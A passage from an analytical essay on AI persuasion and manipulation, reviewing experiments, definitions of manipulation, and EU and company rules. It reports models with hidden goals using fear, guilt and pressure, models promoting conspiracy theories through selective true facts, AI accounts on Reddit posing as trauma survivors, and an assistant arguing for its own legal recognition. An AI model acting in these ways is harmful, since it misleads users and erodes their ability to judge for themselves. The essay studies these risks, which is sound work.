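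On average, then, the truth gave a model no consistent advantage unless the researchers told it to be truthful. OpenAI's GPT-5.2 was an exception. When the researchers told it to promote a theory, it usually argued against it instead, and belief in it fell by 14 points. Of the three other recent models, Claude made the fewest false claims but raised belief the most. Three models are too few to show much, but this result fits the earlier evidence that lying is not what makes a model persuasive.

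The truth did have some advantages. In the first experiment, 16 per cent of people moved by at least 40 points when the model argued against their theory, compared with 7 per cent when it argued for it. Corrections also worked. After the model had promoted a theory, people had a second conversation in which its false claims were rebutted, and they ended up believing the theory 5.8 points less than at the start. However, they had this conversation immediately, and someone misled by a chatbot at home may never get a correction.

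The truthful version of GPT-4o sometimes refused to argue for the theory, or began to and ended up arguing against it. When it did make the case, it still raised belief in the theory by selecting suggestive facts and leaving out their context. Researchers call this paltering, or misleading people with true statements. The assembly's leaflet does the same thing. A reader who checked each claim would find nothing wrong unless she knew what was missing.

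The same technology can give people a fairer picture. In *Reducing belief in conspiracy theories as they unfold using large language models*, Costello, Rabb and colleagues (2026) used a chatbot to reduce belief in conspiracy theories about the 2024 attempt to assassinate Donald Trump and the 2025 killing of the activist Charlie Kirk, soon after each event. According to New Atlas' *Purpose-built chatbot debunks conspiracy theories*, the chatbot asked people for their evidence, told them when too little was known to draw a conclusion, and referred them to other sources. This experiment comes about as close as any to persuading people with reasons.

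### Do manipulative tactics help?

*Evaluating Language Models for Harmful Manipulation* (2026), by Akbulut, Elasmar and colleagues at Google DeepMind, tested manipulation directly, with 10,101 participants in the UK, the US and India. Participants considered a public policy, divided an imaginary sum between a safe and a risky investment fund, or chose between two invented food supplements. One group talked to a version of Gemini 3 Pro that had a hidden goal and instructions to use manipulative tactics, such as appeals to fear or guilt, false promises and pressure to conform. A second group talked to a version with the same hidden goal but instructions not to deceive anyone. A third group read one-sided information cards and did not use AI.

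In the conversations about policy, the researchers found the tactics in 30.3 per cent of the first version's replies and 8.8 per cent of the second's, even though nobody had told the second version to use them. Both versions changed people's opinions on policy more often than the cards did, but the first was not detectably better than the second. In the investment and health tasks, the first did better on some measures but not on others. So the frequency of manipulative tactics did not consistently predict success.

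Some tactics may have backfired. People were less likely to change their minds in conversations where the model appealed to fear or guilt, and more likely to in conversations where it attacked other groups or made the person doubt their surroundings. But these are only correlations. The model may have appealed to fear more often with people who were already resisting and would have been hard to persuade anyway.

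The small added effect of manipulation does not show that AI persuades honestly. Both versions hid their goal, which is manipulation on some accounts, and comparing them cannot show how much hiding it mattered. The list of tactics also omits the selective use of true facts, which changed people's beliefs about conspiracy theories and is hard to spot in a single reply.

### Persuasion that people do not know about

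In most of these experiments, people agree to take part, are paid, and stay in a political conversation they might not have started themselves. *Eight weeks of stealth AI persuasion has little effect on political views* (Velez, Nikolovski and Kalla, 2026) tested something closer to everyday use by giving 3,160 people a chatbot for eight weeks. For one group, the chatbot covertly argued against the user's view on an economic policy whenever the subject came up naturally. The others used an ordinary chatbot, and some of them then had a single, openly persuasive conversation.

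Eight weeks of covert argument moved opinion by the equivalent of about 1 percentage point on a yes-or-no question about the policy, compared with 21 points for the one open conversation. Velez and colleagues conclude that survey experiments probably overstate the danger to democracy, because a chatbot cannot force its users to discuss politics.

People may rarely have talked to the chatbot about economic policy, giving it few chances to argue, so this result does not show that an argument loses its force when its purpose is hidden. A system that raised the subject itself, or that people consulted every day about how to vote, could have a larger effect. But the result suggests that the 13 points from a paid conversation are a poor guide to a chatbot's effect in ordinary use. *Where is all the AI persuasion?* (Tadepalli, 2026) similarly argues that AI's success in studies has not carried over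 to the real world. It is hard to know how much weight to give this argument, because a covert campaign would try to leave no evidence.

Between November 2024 and March 2025, researchers at the University of Zurich ran an experiment using AI accounts on r/ChangeMyView, a Reddit forum where people post opinions and invite others to change them. They did not tell the users or ask for their consent. They informed the moderators after the experiment ended, and the moderators made it public in April 2025. Reddit's chief legal officer called it "deeply wrong on both a moral and legal level", and the researchers withdrew their paper.

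Jaidka and Ahmed (2026), in *How Far Did They Go?*, analysed the 1,532 comments that the moderators released. For some comments, other models had guessed the user's age, gender, ethnicity and politics from earlier posts. The system wrote 16 possible replies to each post, and a model picked the one to publish. In 43 per cent of the comments the AI claimed an identity, such as a member of a profession or a trauma survivor, and in 65 per cent it appealed to personal experience. Jaidka and Ahmed used another model to classify the comments, so the figures are approximate, but they are too high to be the result of classification errors alone.

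The comments contained arguments that users could answer, but many of these rested on invented experiences. If a trauma counsellor says that a policy harms her patients, a reader has some reason to believe it. If the comment comes from a program posing as a counsellor, the reader wrongly thinks she has that reason. The professor who falsely claims to be independent misleads readers in the same way. The released comments do not show how well the deception worked. Users gave the accounts the forum's mark for a changed mind, reportedly between 6 and 12 times each, but we can't tell from this how many would have changed their minds after reading an honest reply.

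### From individual opinions to groups

Nearly all of these experiments measure what one person thinks after talking to one AI. A few also measure donations or willingness to sign a petition. But an institution depends on many people at once, and Akbulut and colleagues acknowledge that their method only partly addresses the manipulation of groups.

The best-known work on AI and groups is about mediation. In 2024, Michael Henry Tessler and colleagues at Google DeepMind published tests of a system they called the Habermas Machine, after the philosopher. Small groups of people in the UK wrote down their opinions on a political question. A model drafted statements that the group might endorse, predicted how each member would rank them, and offered the one with the highest predicted ranking overall. The model then revised that statement using the members' criticisms. Across experiments with 5,734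 participants, people preferred the model's statements to those of human mediators, and groups were less divided afterwards. The researchers got similar results in a virtual citizens' assembly with a representative sample of the UK population.

The system had no side to argue for, and the members could see and criticise every draft. In these respects they had more control than people in the persuasion experiments did. But a mediator has some of the power of a parliamentary speaker who sets the order of votes. Suppose four in five members would endorse either of two statements about housing, only one of which mentions tenants' rights. A mediator biased towards one outcome could always offer the statement that favoured that outcome, and no one in the group would have reason to complain about the wording.

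In later projects, AI agents take part in the discussion. *Scaling public input on AI policy with pluralistic agents* (2026) includes an experiment in which agents exchange messages with people. To protect the participants, the researchers told the agents not to manipulate, deceive or threaten anyone, for example by falsely saying that a celebrity held some opinion. A false claim about what most of the group thought would be just as easy to make and would probably matter more to an institution.

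Such a claim would act on perceived norms, which were not the main outcome in the persuasion experiments. The conspiracy study comes closest, because it measured what people would say in public. In its last experiment, participants wrote a social media post about their theory before and after the conversation, and said how likely they were to share it. After a model argued against the theory, the share who would post in its favour fell by 24 percentage points and the share who would post against it rose by 22. Models that argued for the theory had little effect on what people would post, even when they raised belief in it.

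This is encouraging, because other people can't see a belief that someone keeps private. If the pattern held outside the experiment, AI that spread false theories would affect what people believed more than what they said to their neighbours. This would create the kind of gap between private and public opinion that Kuran described, though here the gap would slow the theories' spread. However, the experiment used mock posts, and a real campaign could avoid relying on people to post by using AI accounts instead. The Reddit experiment did not test this, since its accounts left about one comment per discussion, far too few to look like a crowd.

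Acceptance of an institution is even further from what the studies measured. A resident whose rating of the citizens' assembly rises from 40 to 53 after talking to an AI may still refuse to follow a ruling that puts new flats at the end of her road, or wait to see what other towns do. *AI Weakens, But Does Not Strengthen, Political Attitudes* describes an experiment in which conversations with AI made people less confident in their political views for up to 21 days, but did not make them more confident when the AI took their side. If that were generally true, AI might be better at undermining confidence in an old court than at building confidence in a new assembly. But the DeepMind study found that AI could strengthen people's existing views on investments and public policy, and neither study measured whether people would obey a court they had come to doubt.

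An experiment on acceptance would need to randomly assign whole towns rather than individuals, because each resident's acceptance depends partly on her neighbours. Researchers would offer the AI conversations in half the towns and ask residents in all the towns what they expected others to do. They would then wait for a ruling that most people disliked and see which councils followed it.

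## Do the tests still work when the persuader is a far more capable AI?

An AI far more persuasive than any human might often not need to lie. Hackenburg and colleagues found that a model told to make up information about political issues was no more persuasive than one told to use facts. Lying may matter more when the conclusion is false, since GPT-4o was worse at promoting conspiracy theories when Costello and colleagues told it to be truthful. But a more capable system could probably find more true claims to use in either case. Economists have worked out how far someone can steer an audience with honest evidence alone, even when the audience reasons perfectly and knows what the persuader is doing.

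### How an honest prosecutor can convict innocent people

Kamenica and Gentzkow (2011), in *Bayesian Persuasion*, imagine a prosecutor and a judge who both know that 30 per cent of defendants are guilty. The judge wants to convict the guilty and acquit the innocent. She minds both kinds of mistake equally, so she convicts whenever guilt is at least 50 per cent likely. The prosecutor just wants convictions. He chooses the investigation, for example which forensic tests to run and what to ask an expert witness, but he must by law report the full result. The judge knows how he designed the investigation.

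If he investigates nothing, she acquits everyone, because each defendant is probably innocent. If he runs a perfect test, she convicts 30 defendants in 100. He does best with a test that gives a "guilty" result for every guilty defendant and for three in seven of the innocent ones. Out of 100 defendants:

- All 30 guilty defendants get a "guilty" result.
- 30 of the 70 innocent defendants also get a "guilty" result, because 3/7 × 70 = 30.
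- The other 40 innocent defendants get an "innocent" result.

After a "guilty" result, the chance of guilt is 30/60, or 50 per cent. This is just enough for the judge, so she convicts 60 defendants, although she knows that 70 are innocent. (If she refused to convict on a tie, the prosecutor could give a "guilty" result to 29 innocent defendants instead of 30, and she would convict 59.)

The prosecutor has not changed what the judge believes on average. In 40 per cent of cases she becomes certain the defendant is innocent, and in 60 per cent she thinks guilt is 50 per cent likely. Her average estimate of the probability of guilt is therefore 0.4 × 0 + 0.6 × 0.5 = 0.3, the same as before. The prosecutor gains because she switches from acquitting to convicting at 50 per cent, and he raises her estimate to exactly that level in as many cases as he can. The judge makes no more correct decisions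 than she would have made without his test. By acquitting everyone she would have decided 70 of 100 cases correctly, and with the test she convicts 30 guilty people and acquits 40 innocent ones, which is also 70.

A campaign for the citizens' assembly could do the same. Suppose residents will accept the assembly if they think it is at least 50 per cent likely to get homes built faster, and they now put the chance at 30 per cent. An AI could design a trial that is certain to succeed if the assembly does get homes built faster, and has a three in seven chance of succeeding if it doesn't. The campaign could publish both the design and the result and still have a 60 per cent chance of winning residents over.

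Kamenica and Gentzkow also show that no other way of communicating would get the prosecutor more convictions. So even an enormously intelligent prosecutor could not convict more than 60 in 100 defendants, as long as the judge reasoned perfectly and knew how the prosecutor had produced the evidence. The danger from a very capable persuader therefore comes from the ways real audiences differ from this judge.

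Suppose the judge thinks the prosecutor tests each defendant once, but he secretly repeats the test up to three times and reports the first "guilty" result. Every result he reports is real. If the repeated results are independent, an innocent defendant now has a 1 − (4/7)³, or 81 per cent, chance of a "guilty" result. The judge convicts about 87 defendants in 100. She thinks each of them is 50 per cent likely to be guilty, when the true figure is about 34 per cent.

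The US Supreme Court forbade prosecutors this sort of concealment in Brady v. Maryland (1963), which requires them to disclose important evidence that favours the accused. Political campaigners usually have no such duty, so residents who learn of one successful trial run of the assembly may not know how many others failed.

### Tarsney's definition

The prosecutor who tests each defendant once, and says so, tells no lies and hides nothing, so most definitions of manipulation are hard to apply to him. Tarsney (2024), in *Deception and Manipulation in Generative AI*, proposes judging influence by its effect on people's choices and beliefs. A statement is manipulative if it tends to lead people away from the choices they would endorse under semi-ideal conditions, and deceptive if it tends to lead them away from the beliefs they would endorse under those conditions. Conditions are semi-ideal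 when someone has all the relevant publicly available information and enough time to think about it. Tarsney does not assume that the person reasons well, because someone would then have to decide what counts as good reasoning. Researchers could in principle put a person in these conditions and see what they conclude.

Suppose a resident thinks the assembly is 40 per cent likely to get homes built faster, and would think it 60 per cent likely under semi-ideal conditions. By the definition, an AI that raises her estimate to 70 per cent has not deceived her, because she is now 10 points from the semi-ideal figure instead of 20. Raising it to 85 per cent would deceive her, because she would then be 25 points away. The definition therefore permits some exaggeration, which seems a weakness.

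Tarsney doesn't require manipulation to be intentional. Philosophers disagree about whether language models have intentions, and even if they do, it would be hard to find out what a particular model intended. A campaign might use a model to write a different text message to each voter, and some of the messages might mislead people without any staff member knowing or wanting it. Those voters would be just as misled as if someone had planned it. Tarsney also drops the requirement that manipulation be covert, since advertisements can manipulate people who know what advertisements are for. He doesn't require it to bypass reasoning either, because someone who believes a reliable adviser may reach the same conclusion she would have reached by thinking carefully.

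He uses each person's own considered view as the standard, rather than what is actually good for her, to rule out paternalism. Otherwise an AI could hide evidence of vaccine side effects and claim that it had manipulated nobody, because vaccination is good for people.

Tarsney would hold AI to a stricter standard than people. We tolerate a lot of mild deception from one another. A lawyer says she is confident the jury will acquit her client, and a car maker advertises a safety award without mentioning that a competitor won one from a more credible organisation. Tarsney thinks the harm is manageable because we expect it, and because people are too similar in ability to take much advantage of one another this way. A very capable AI might do serious harm with equally mild deception. It could talk to millions of people at once, and a party that got the newest system a few months before its rivals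 might win an election with it. People may also come to rely on AI without checking it. Tarsney trusts his navigation app so completely that it could easily send him past particular restaurants.

In *Defining Strategic AI Deception Through Generalized Propositional Attitudes*, Berger objects that definitions based only on behaviour treat simple, fairly harmless cases like the most dangerous ones. In Berger's view, a system deceives strategically only if it has states that work like beliefs and desires, and misleads someone because it "wants" them to believe something it "believes" is false. These states need only guide behaviour in the right way, so even a thermostat has very simple ones.

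Berger's definition is better for finding dangerous systems because, as Tarsney acknowledges, a system that is trying to mislead people will probably find more ways to do it than one that isn't. Tarsney's is better for protecting an audience, because people need protection whether or not anything is trying to mislead them.

### Who decides what information is relevant?

No one can give a resident "all relevant information" about the assembly. Suppose 2,000 reports, court rulings and newspaper articles are relevant. Somebody has to pick perhaps 20 and decide which she should read first. If an AI does this, it can influence what she would endorse under semi-ideal conditions, and that endorsement is supposed to be the test of whether the AI has manipulated her.

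The order of the documents may matter as well as the choice of documents. *JANUS* (2026), which evaluates how language models with a goal use true facts to give people a distorted picture, draws on earlier findings that the order of arguments and the precision of numbers affect how important people think something is. Suppose 60 per cent of residents would endorse the assembly if they read about its successes first, but only 40 per cent if they read about its costs first. Then what the public would endorse depends on the order, and an AI could choose the order that gave the result that suited its goal.

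A defender of Tarsney could say that an influence is manipulative only if people would reject its result after every fair selection of the evidence. This avoids the arbitrary choice, but an AI could then steer people to any of a wide range of results without breaking the rule. On a question as open as who should decide about housing, that range might include both the assembly and the councils.

The definition also takes the available information as given. A perfect test would have shown which defendants were innocent, but the prosecutor never ran it, so there are no results for the judge to see. With all the existing information, she would still convict the same 60 people, so Tarsney's definition clears the prosecutor. Read strictly, it may even clear the prosecutor who repeats the test in secret, because the results he hides are not publicly available. Counting whatever the persuader knows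 as available could fix this, but it's harder to fix the definition for a persuader who deliberately avoids finding something out.

Tarsney admits that researchers could not apply the definition directly on a large scale. They would have to compare what people believed before and after talking to the AI with what they endorsed after long study, across many people and many questions. He estimates that this would take thousands of hours of human work for a single model. The safeguards he proposes therefore rely partly on other AI systems, and someone would have to decide what those systems treated as relevant.

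The assembly's members would have the same problem, since 150 residents with no special knowledge of housing would depend on whoever chose their witnesses. Letting supporters and opponents of a plan each choose half the witnesses would be sensible. This would stop either side from choosing them all, though it wouldn't produce all the relevant information.

### The earlier tests applied to a far more capable AI

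A test of manipulation can stop being useful in two ways. A capable AI might pass it while still steering people in any direction. Or the test might still identify manipulation correctly but depend on facts the audience can't discover.

| Test | Does it work for a far more capable AI? |
|---|---|
| Does the persuader give people reasons? | No |
| Does the persuader avoid causing false beliefs? | In principle, but the audience cannot apply it |
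| Is the influence open? | In principle, but the audience can apply only part of it |
| Does the persuader care whether its method reveals reasons? | In principle, but the audience cannot apply it |
| Would the method work if the persuader announced it? | No |
| Do people keep control over the process? | Yes, if they secure that control in advance |

**Reasons.** The prosecutor who tests each defendant once gives the judge a real reason to convict, and she weighs it properly. An AI could search millions of true arguments for the few most likely to move one resident. The resident could consider those few carefully and still reach the conclusion the AI was aiming for, because she would never see the arguments it left out. If its goal had been to make her oppose the assembly, it could have found good reasons for that too.

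**False beliefs.** Misleading people is still wrong, but they often can't tell when it is happening. Jones, Wong and colleagues (2026), in *Do People Trust AI Assistants Even When They Are Consistently Wrong?*, had people answer questions on topics such as physics and probability, then discuss five of those questions with a language model. The model always argued for the right answer with some people and always for the wrong one with others. When people learned the correct answer after each conversation, the reliable model persuaded them 67 per cent of the time and the unreliable one 21 per cent. Without this feedback, the figures were 38 and 48 per cent.

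Residents deciding about an institution rarely get such feedback. They might wait ten years to find out whether the assembly improved housing, and even then they would not know how the councils would have done.

**Openness.** Orchinik and Rand (2026), in *A light-touch AI literacy intervention helps protect against AI political persuasion*, warned some people that language models can be told to persuade and may present information selectively. In two experiments with 3,208 Americans, one of them about housing policy, the warning reduced the model's persuasive effect by about half. In the other experiment, also telling some people which side the model would take made no detectable difference.

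Openness therefore helps, but much of the effect remains. Good arguments may account for part of the remaining effect and part of what the warning removed. The experiments do not show whether people became more careful or just more stubborn.

An AI can easily disclose that it is trying to persuade someone and who is paying for the persuasion. It may not be able to explain, in terms that person can follow, why it chose a particular argument for them at that moment. If influence counts as hidden whenever people cannot understand how it works, even an honest AI tutor will fail the test. A narrower test that covers only the persuader's purpose and sponsor is more reasonable, but the audience will need someone else to check that the disclosure is true.

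**State of mind.** On Klenk's account, whether a persuader is manipulating someone depends on whether it would have changed its method if the method had not revealed reasons. This is hard to find out about a politician, but researchers can rerun an AI with different instructions. When Costello and colleagues told four models to promote conspiracy theories, Claude Opus 4.6 tried in 97 per cent of conversations, Grok 4 in 94 per cent, Gemini 3 Pro in 88 per cent and GPT-5.2 in 21 per cent. Whatever goes on inside these systems, three of them nearly always argued for what they were told to. A resident in one conversation can't see this pattern, and a more capable system might behave differently when it recognised a test.

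**Publicity.** Kant knew that someone with far superior power has little need to hide his plans, and the same may be true of someone with far superior skill at persuasion. *Risks from AI persuasion*, an essay based largely on the ideas of the researcher Carl Shulman, describes "highly competent persuasion" as a case where people learn beforehand that an AI may lie to them and show them fake videos, then talk to it for as long as they like, and about half come away trusting it more than any other source. The essay also gives a reason to doubt that this is possible, since people probably evolved to resist manipulation by strangers. An AI that could do it would pass the publicity test, though one that invented a crowd of supporters would still fail.

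**Control.** Ammann's test concerns whether people direct a change in their values and can slow, stop or reverse it. They can often check this even when they can't judge the arguments. A resident can usually tell whether she started a conversation, can hear the other side and will be able to vote again next year. The judge could also protect herself from the prosecutor, even if he is cleverer than she is, by ordering a better test of her own.

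This test also has a weakness, because an AI could leave people free to stop listening while making sure that they never want to. The same essay gives the example of a woman who lets an AI assistant summarise the news for her because it has given her good advice on everyday matters, where she can see that it is right. She can switch it off whenever she likes, but everything she reads suggests that she has no need to. Control is therefore most useful when people arrange it before they start to trust the system, for example by fixing the date of a second vote or choosing a rival source that the AI does not filter.

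### Does the method favour true conclusions?

People who can't check an AI's arguments might still be able to judge its method. In *Guided By The Beauty Of Our Weapons*, the blogger Scott Alexander distinguishes symmetric weapons, which work equally well for either side, from asymmetric ones, which work better for people who are right. Violence is symmetric, and so are emotional speeches, which worked for both Martin Luther King and Hitler. Alexander says that someone who wins with symmetric weapons wins "by coincidence". He thinks logical debate is asymmetric, because in good conditions the side that is right can produce stronger evidence.

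This suggests that a method of persuasion deserves trust if it works better for true conclusions than for false ones. One can express the idea with Bayes's rule, which says how evidence should change the odds of a claim:

odds after being convinced = odds before × (chance of being convinced if the claim is true ÷ chance of being convinced if it is false).

If an AI convinces people of 80 per cent of true claims and 20 per cent of false ones, the ratio is 4, and a claim that was 50 per cent likely to be true becomes 80 per cent likely once the AI has convinced someone of it. If it convinces them of 80 per cent of both, the ratio is 1, and convincing someone of a claim is no evidence that the claim is true.

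Greater skill can make this worse. A chess grandmaster will beat a beginner with either colour, so her win doesn't show that her colour had an advantage. An AI that can convince people of 99 per cent of true claims and 95 per cent of false ones is only about 1.04 times as likely to convince them of a true claim as of a false one. Alexander's own conditions for a productive debate include that both people can look things up, have no audience cheering them on, and understand that they are roughly equal in intelligence.

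Tarsney is more optimistic. He thinks it is generally easier to lead people towards what they would believe under semi-ideal conditions than away from it. Someone who tells the truth can just present the evidence, while a deceiver has to keep the story consistent and hope that nobody finds facts that contradict it. Most scams fool only a tiny fraction of their targets. Great intelligence hasn't made people irresistibly persuasive either. Plato could not get the Syracusans to adopt his ideal state, and Einstein could not get the world to give up nuclear weapons. These examples are reassuring about differences in intelligence between humans, but they may be weak evidence about the much larger gap between humans and a far more capable AI.

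The experiments only partly support his optimism, because in ordinary conditions AI seems to persuade people of falsehoods nearly as well as truths. Models promoted conspiracy theories about as effectively as they argued against them, though arguing against them produced more very large changes of mind. Jones and colleagues found that arguing for the truth gave a model an advantage only when people were already very confident in their answer.

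Developers can partly change this. The instruction to be truthful weakened GPT-4o's case for the theories much more than its case against them. Some of the difference came from the 15 per cent of conversations in which the model did not promote the theory as instructed, after which people believed the theory 14 points less. When it did promote the theory, it still had 64 per cent of the standard model's effect.

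People talking to a model cannot easily tell which kind they have. In one of the experiments, people rated the arguments of the model promoting conspiracy theories as stronger than those of the model arguing against them (4.11 out of 5, compared with 3.84). They thought the two models were about equally unbiased, and the one promoting conspiracy theories increased their trust in AI more. Someone else would therefore need to measure a system's asymmetry, perhaps by having it argue both sides of questions whose answers the researchers know. Even then, a system that favoured the truth in physics might not do so in politics.

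Institutions are also harder to test because whether people should accept one is not always a matter of fact. Whether a lottery should confer authority, for example, is partly a question of values. For such questions, one would have to ask whether the method works better for arrangements that people would endorse under fair conditions, which again raises the problem of who chooses the information. Self-fulfilling claims are a worse problem, because an AI might make it true that most people accept the assembly, or that most reject it, just by convincing everyone that this is so. A method that led people only to true beliefs could still produce either result.

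### Doctors and teachers also know more than their audience

One could reply that none of this is unique to AI. Patients can't check most of what their doctors tell them, nor can pupils check most of what their physics teachers say, but we don't usually say they are being manipulated. A doctor who recommends an operation may choose which facts to mention and put them in the order she thinks will help the patient decide.

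This reply is right that a gap in ability is not itself manipulation, since otherwise nobody could honestly advise anyone who knew less. It would also be foolish to ignore an AI's advice about medicine or housing just because it knew more than any human, as that knowledge might be what made the advice worth having. But patients have reasons to trust doctors that don't depend on understanding the medicine, and some of those reasons may be missing for a very capable AI.

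If a doctor recommends an unnecessary operation, a colleague who reads her notes may notice. But when an AI is far better than every human at a subject, people can check its work only slowly, in part, or with the help of other AI systems.

Patients can also get a second opinion. This works because doctors have different teachers, employers and habits, so they are unlikely to make all the same mistakes. But two AI systems may have learned from much the same data, or be copies of a single model with different names. If so, the second system's agreement would add little evidence that the first is right.

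A doctor who deceives patients can lose her licence, and patients can sue her. Fear of this keeps some doctors honest. It's harder to say who should answer for an AI's misleading advice if nobody intended it, and the user may never know that the advice was misleading. An AI may also not have the professional duties that require a doctor to put her patient's interests first.

It also matters how many people depend on a single source. Suppose a million patients see 1,000 doctors, and each doctor independently has a 5 per cent chance of believing in a harmful treatment. About 50 doctors will recommend it to about 50,000 patients. The other patients will do better, and somebody will probably notice the difference. Now suppose the million patients all consult one AI with the same 5 per cent chance of error. The expected number of misled patients is still 50,000, but there is a 95 per cent chance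 that the AI misleads nobody and a 5 per cent chance that it misleads all million, leaving no unaffected group for comparison.

Shared errors are especially dangerous to institutions, because institutions depend on what people expect of one another. If 50 doctors wrongly told their patients that a court was corrupt, most people would go on accepting the court. If one AI told everybody this, each person might stop accepting the court and correctly expect the others to stop too.

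A good teacher also tries to make herself unnecessary. Pupils who learn to check a proof no longer have to take her word for it. A system trained to persuade has no such aim, and may do better if people keep relying on it. Developers could get the same result by accident if they train a system on whether users like its answers, since users may prefer to hear what they already believe.

All of these differences could shrink. Developers might build AI systems that make different mistakes from one another, and a government might hold companies responsible for what their systems tell people. An AI could also be easier to supervise than a doctor in some ways, since it can keep a record of every conversation. The public would then have some of the same grounds for trusting AI that patients have for trusting doctors. But the comparison holds only when the checks on human professions work, and people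 in a town with one doctor, no medical board and no way to travel elsewhere would also have reason to worry.

### An AI that argues for the recognition of AI

Suppose an AI assistant with a hundred million users argues that the law should let AI systems own property and file lawsuits. If enough people agree, AI systems will gain a legal status that the assistant helped create and benefits from.

Leibo, Vezhnevets and colleagues (2025) argue in *A Pragmatic View of AI Personhood* that personhood is always a status of this sort, which communities confer for practical reasons, and that there is no hidden fact about who is really a person. Courts can arrest and sell a ship to pay for damage it has caused, because its owners may be far away and hard to sue. New Zealand made the Whanganui River a legal person in 2017, partly to bring Māori and state law together. Neither depended on anyone thinking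 the ship or the river was conscious. Leibo and colleagues would likewise give an AI only the rights and duties that were useful in its case. For example, if an AI earned enough to pay for its own servers and kept running after its owner's death, a court might need to be able to seize its money.

Having a stake in the outcome doesn't disqualify a persuader. Suffragists argued for their own right to vote, and formerly enslaved people argued for the abolition of slavery. It would have been absurd to ignore them because they stood to gain. If AI systems have interests that matter, people who refuse to hear them might be repeating an old injustice.

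But unlike the suffragists, the assistant could come close to writing its opponents' speeches and choosing what each voter reads. If a user asked it for the best case against recognising AI, it could give her true but weak arguments, and she might conclude that there were no better ones.

The case is also difficult for the asymmetry test. If Leibo and colleagues are right, no fact about personhood could give the truth an advantage, and general acceptance would make the assistant's conclusion correct. If they are wrong and personhood depends on something like consciousness, there is a fact, but the assistant's eloquence is poor evidence of it. Klenk (2025), in *The Ethics of Generative AI*, points out that these systems invite people to experience their output as coming from someone with intentions, whether or not it does. A system trained on human writing could probably write an equally moving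 plea for recognition whether or not it had anything like consciousness.

On Williams's principle, people's acceptance of the new status would not support it if the assistant's own power had produced that acceptance. It is debatable whether persuasive skill is coercive power in his sense. It would be closer to coercive power once the law recognised AI systems, because they could then use their property to pay for campaigns and go to court to fight repeal.

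A public that wanted to make up its own mind could let AI systems give evidence, as interested parties do in court. It could have people on both sides choose what else voters read, without an AI assistant selecting or summarising it. It could also start by giving AI systems duties, such as making an AI's funds available to anyone it harms, and have any new rights expire after five years unless people voted to renew them.

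## What limits have been set on AI persuasion, and do they work?

Hardly anyone wants to ban AI from changing people's minds, because a good tutor or medical adviser does that too. Governments and AI companies that want to limit AI persuasion therefore have to specify which kinds they object to, which means adopting some test of manipulation.

### The EU's ban on manipulative AI

Article 5 of the European Union's AI Act, which lists prohibited practices, took effect on 2 February 2025, according to artificialintelligenceact.eu. The Future of Privacy Forum's *Red Lines under the EU AI Act* reports that the first proposal covered only subliminal techniques and that the European Parliament pressed to add manipulative and deceptive ones. The law thus started from the narrowest theory of manipulation, influence that bypasses reason, and expanded to cover trickery.

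The European Commission's *EU Commission guidelines on prohibited AI practices established by the AI Act* set out four conditions, all of which must hold before the ban on manipulation applies:

1. Someone puts an AI system on the market, puts it into service or uses it.
2. The system uses subliminal, purposefully manipulative or deceptive techniques.
3. These techniques aim to distort people's behaviour, or have that effect, by appreciably impairing their ability to make an informed decision. People then decide something they would not otherwise have decided.
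4. This causes someone significant harm, or is reasonably likely to.

A company that violates the ban can be fined up to €35 million or 7 per cent of its worldwide annual turnover, whichever is higher. Because the fines are so large, the Commission wants regulators to interpret the ban narrowly.

The ban is broad in some ways. It can apply even if nobody intended the manipulation, since a system may have learned manipulative techniques from its training data. It can also cover techniques that people notice but cannot resist. And the Commission takes guidance from EU consumer law, under which even accurate information can mislead if its presentation distorts a consumer's decision. If an AI had written the citizens' assembly's one-sided leaflet, the leaflet might meet the second condition.

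The European Commission describes lawful persuasion as open about its aims, accurate, and respectful of people's ability to judge for themselves. It may appeal to emotions as well as reason. The Commission also says that persuasion aligns the interests of both parties, whereas manipulation often benefits the manipulator at the other person's expense. This distinction fits shops better than politics, because a tenant who honestly argues to landlords that they should pay more tax is persuading them, even though their interests conflict.

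The fourth condition excludes a great deal from the ban. In one of the Commission's examples, a therapeutic chatbot uses subliminal techniques to help people stop smoking. The ban does not apply, because a little discomfort while quitting is not significant harm. Many people would object to this chatbot for the same reason they object to Barnhill's nurse, who flirts with a patient to get him to take his medicine, but the Act treats manipulation mainly as a way of causing harm.

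Legislators could have banned manipulation without requiring proof of significant harm. The European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026) amended Article 5 in July 2026 but left the ban on manipulation unchanged. It also added a ban on AI systems that make realistic intimate images of an identifiable person without that person's explicit consent, and this ban doesn't require proof of significant harm. It became applicable on 2 December 2026, according to Digital Policy Alert's *Digital Omnibus on AI Regulation prohibiting nudification apps*. A ban on manipulation without a harm condition would be harder to enforce, because it is much easier to establish whether a person consented to an image than whether she was manipulated.

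### The code of practice and the companies' own rules

The AI Act also requires developers of the most capable general-purpose models to assess and reduce large-scale risks. The EU's code of practice for these models, published in July 2025, requires signatories to assess risks including harmful manipulation. The code covers distortion of beliefs as well as behaviour, and mentions large populations and people who make high-stakes decisions. It comes closer than Article 5 to covering the ways an institution might change. However, the code is voluntary, and the EU describes such codes as having limited legal effect.

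AI companies have written their own rules, which they can revise at any time. The January 2026 version of Anthropic's constitution for Claude requires Claude to influence people only by legitimate means, such as evidence, sound arguments, and accurate, relevant appeals to emotion. It also includes a version of the publicity test. If Claude would be uncomfortable telling someone how it was influencing them, or would expect them to be upset if they found out, it should suspect that it is manipulating them. These rules apply to what Claude sincerely asserts. Claude can write a persuasive essay at a user's request without being dishonest, though separate rules about harm still apply.

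The 2025 versions of OpenAI's Model Spec forbid the assistant from steering users towards an agenda of its own, including through selective emphasis. The assistant may write political arguments for a general audience, but it may not exploit the characteristics of a particular person or group to manipulate their political views.

The September 2025 version of Google DeepMind's Frontier Safety Framework sets a threshold for a model's abilities. A model reaches the threshold if someone could use the model to change beliefs and behaviour systematically and substantially in high-stakes situations, and doing so would probably cause severe harm. The company must then consider whether its safeguards are good enough.

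| Rule | What it tests | What it can miss |
|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act, Article 5 | A manipulative technique that causes significant harm | Changes that do no serious harm to any individual |
| EU code of practice | The risk that a model will distort beliefs or behaviour on a large scale | Small effects from many different models |
| Anthropic's constitution | Whether Claude influences people by legitimate means | One-sided material that users ask for and then distribute |
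| OpenAI's Model Spec | Whether the assistant has its own agenda or exploits a group's characteristics | One-sided political material for everyone |
| Google DeepMind's framework | Whether a model could manipulate people well enough to cause severe harm | Effects below the threshold |

### A small shift in a close vote

Anthropic's and OpenAI's rules ban a process, much as a speed limit forbids driving too fast even if nobody gets hurt. Google DeepMind's threshold depends instead on a harmful result. Article 5 applies only when there is both a forbidden process and a harmful result, so it covers less than either kind of rule would alone.

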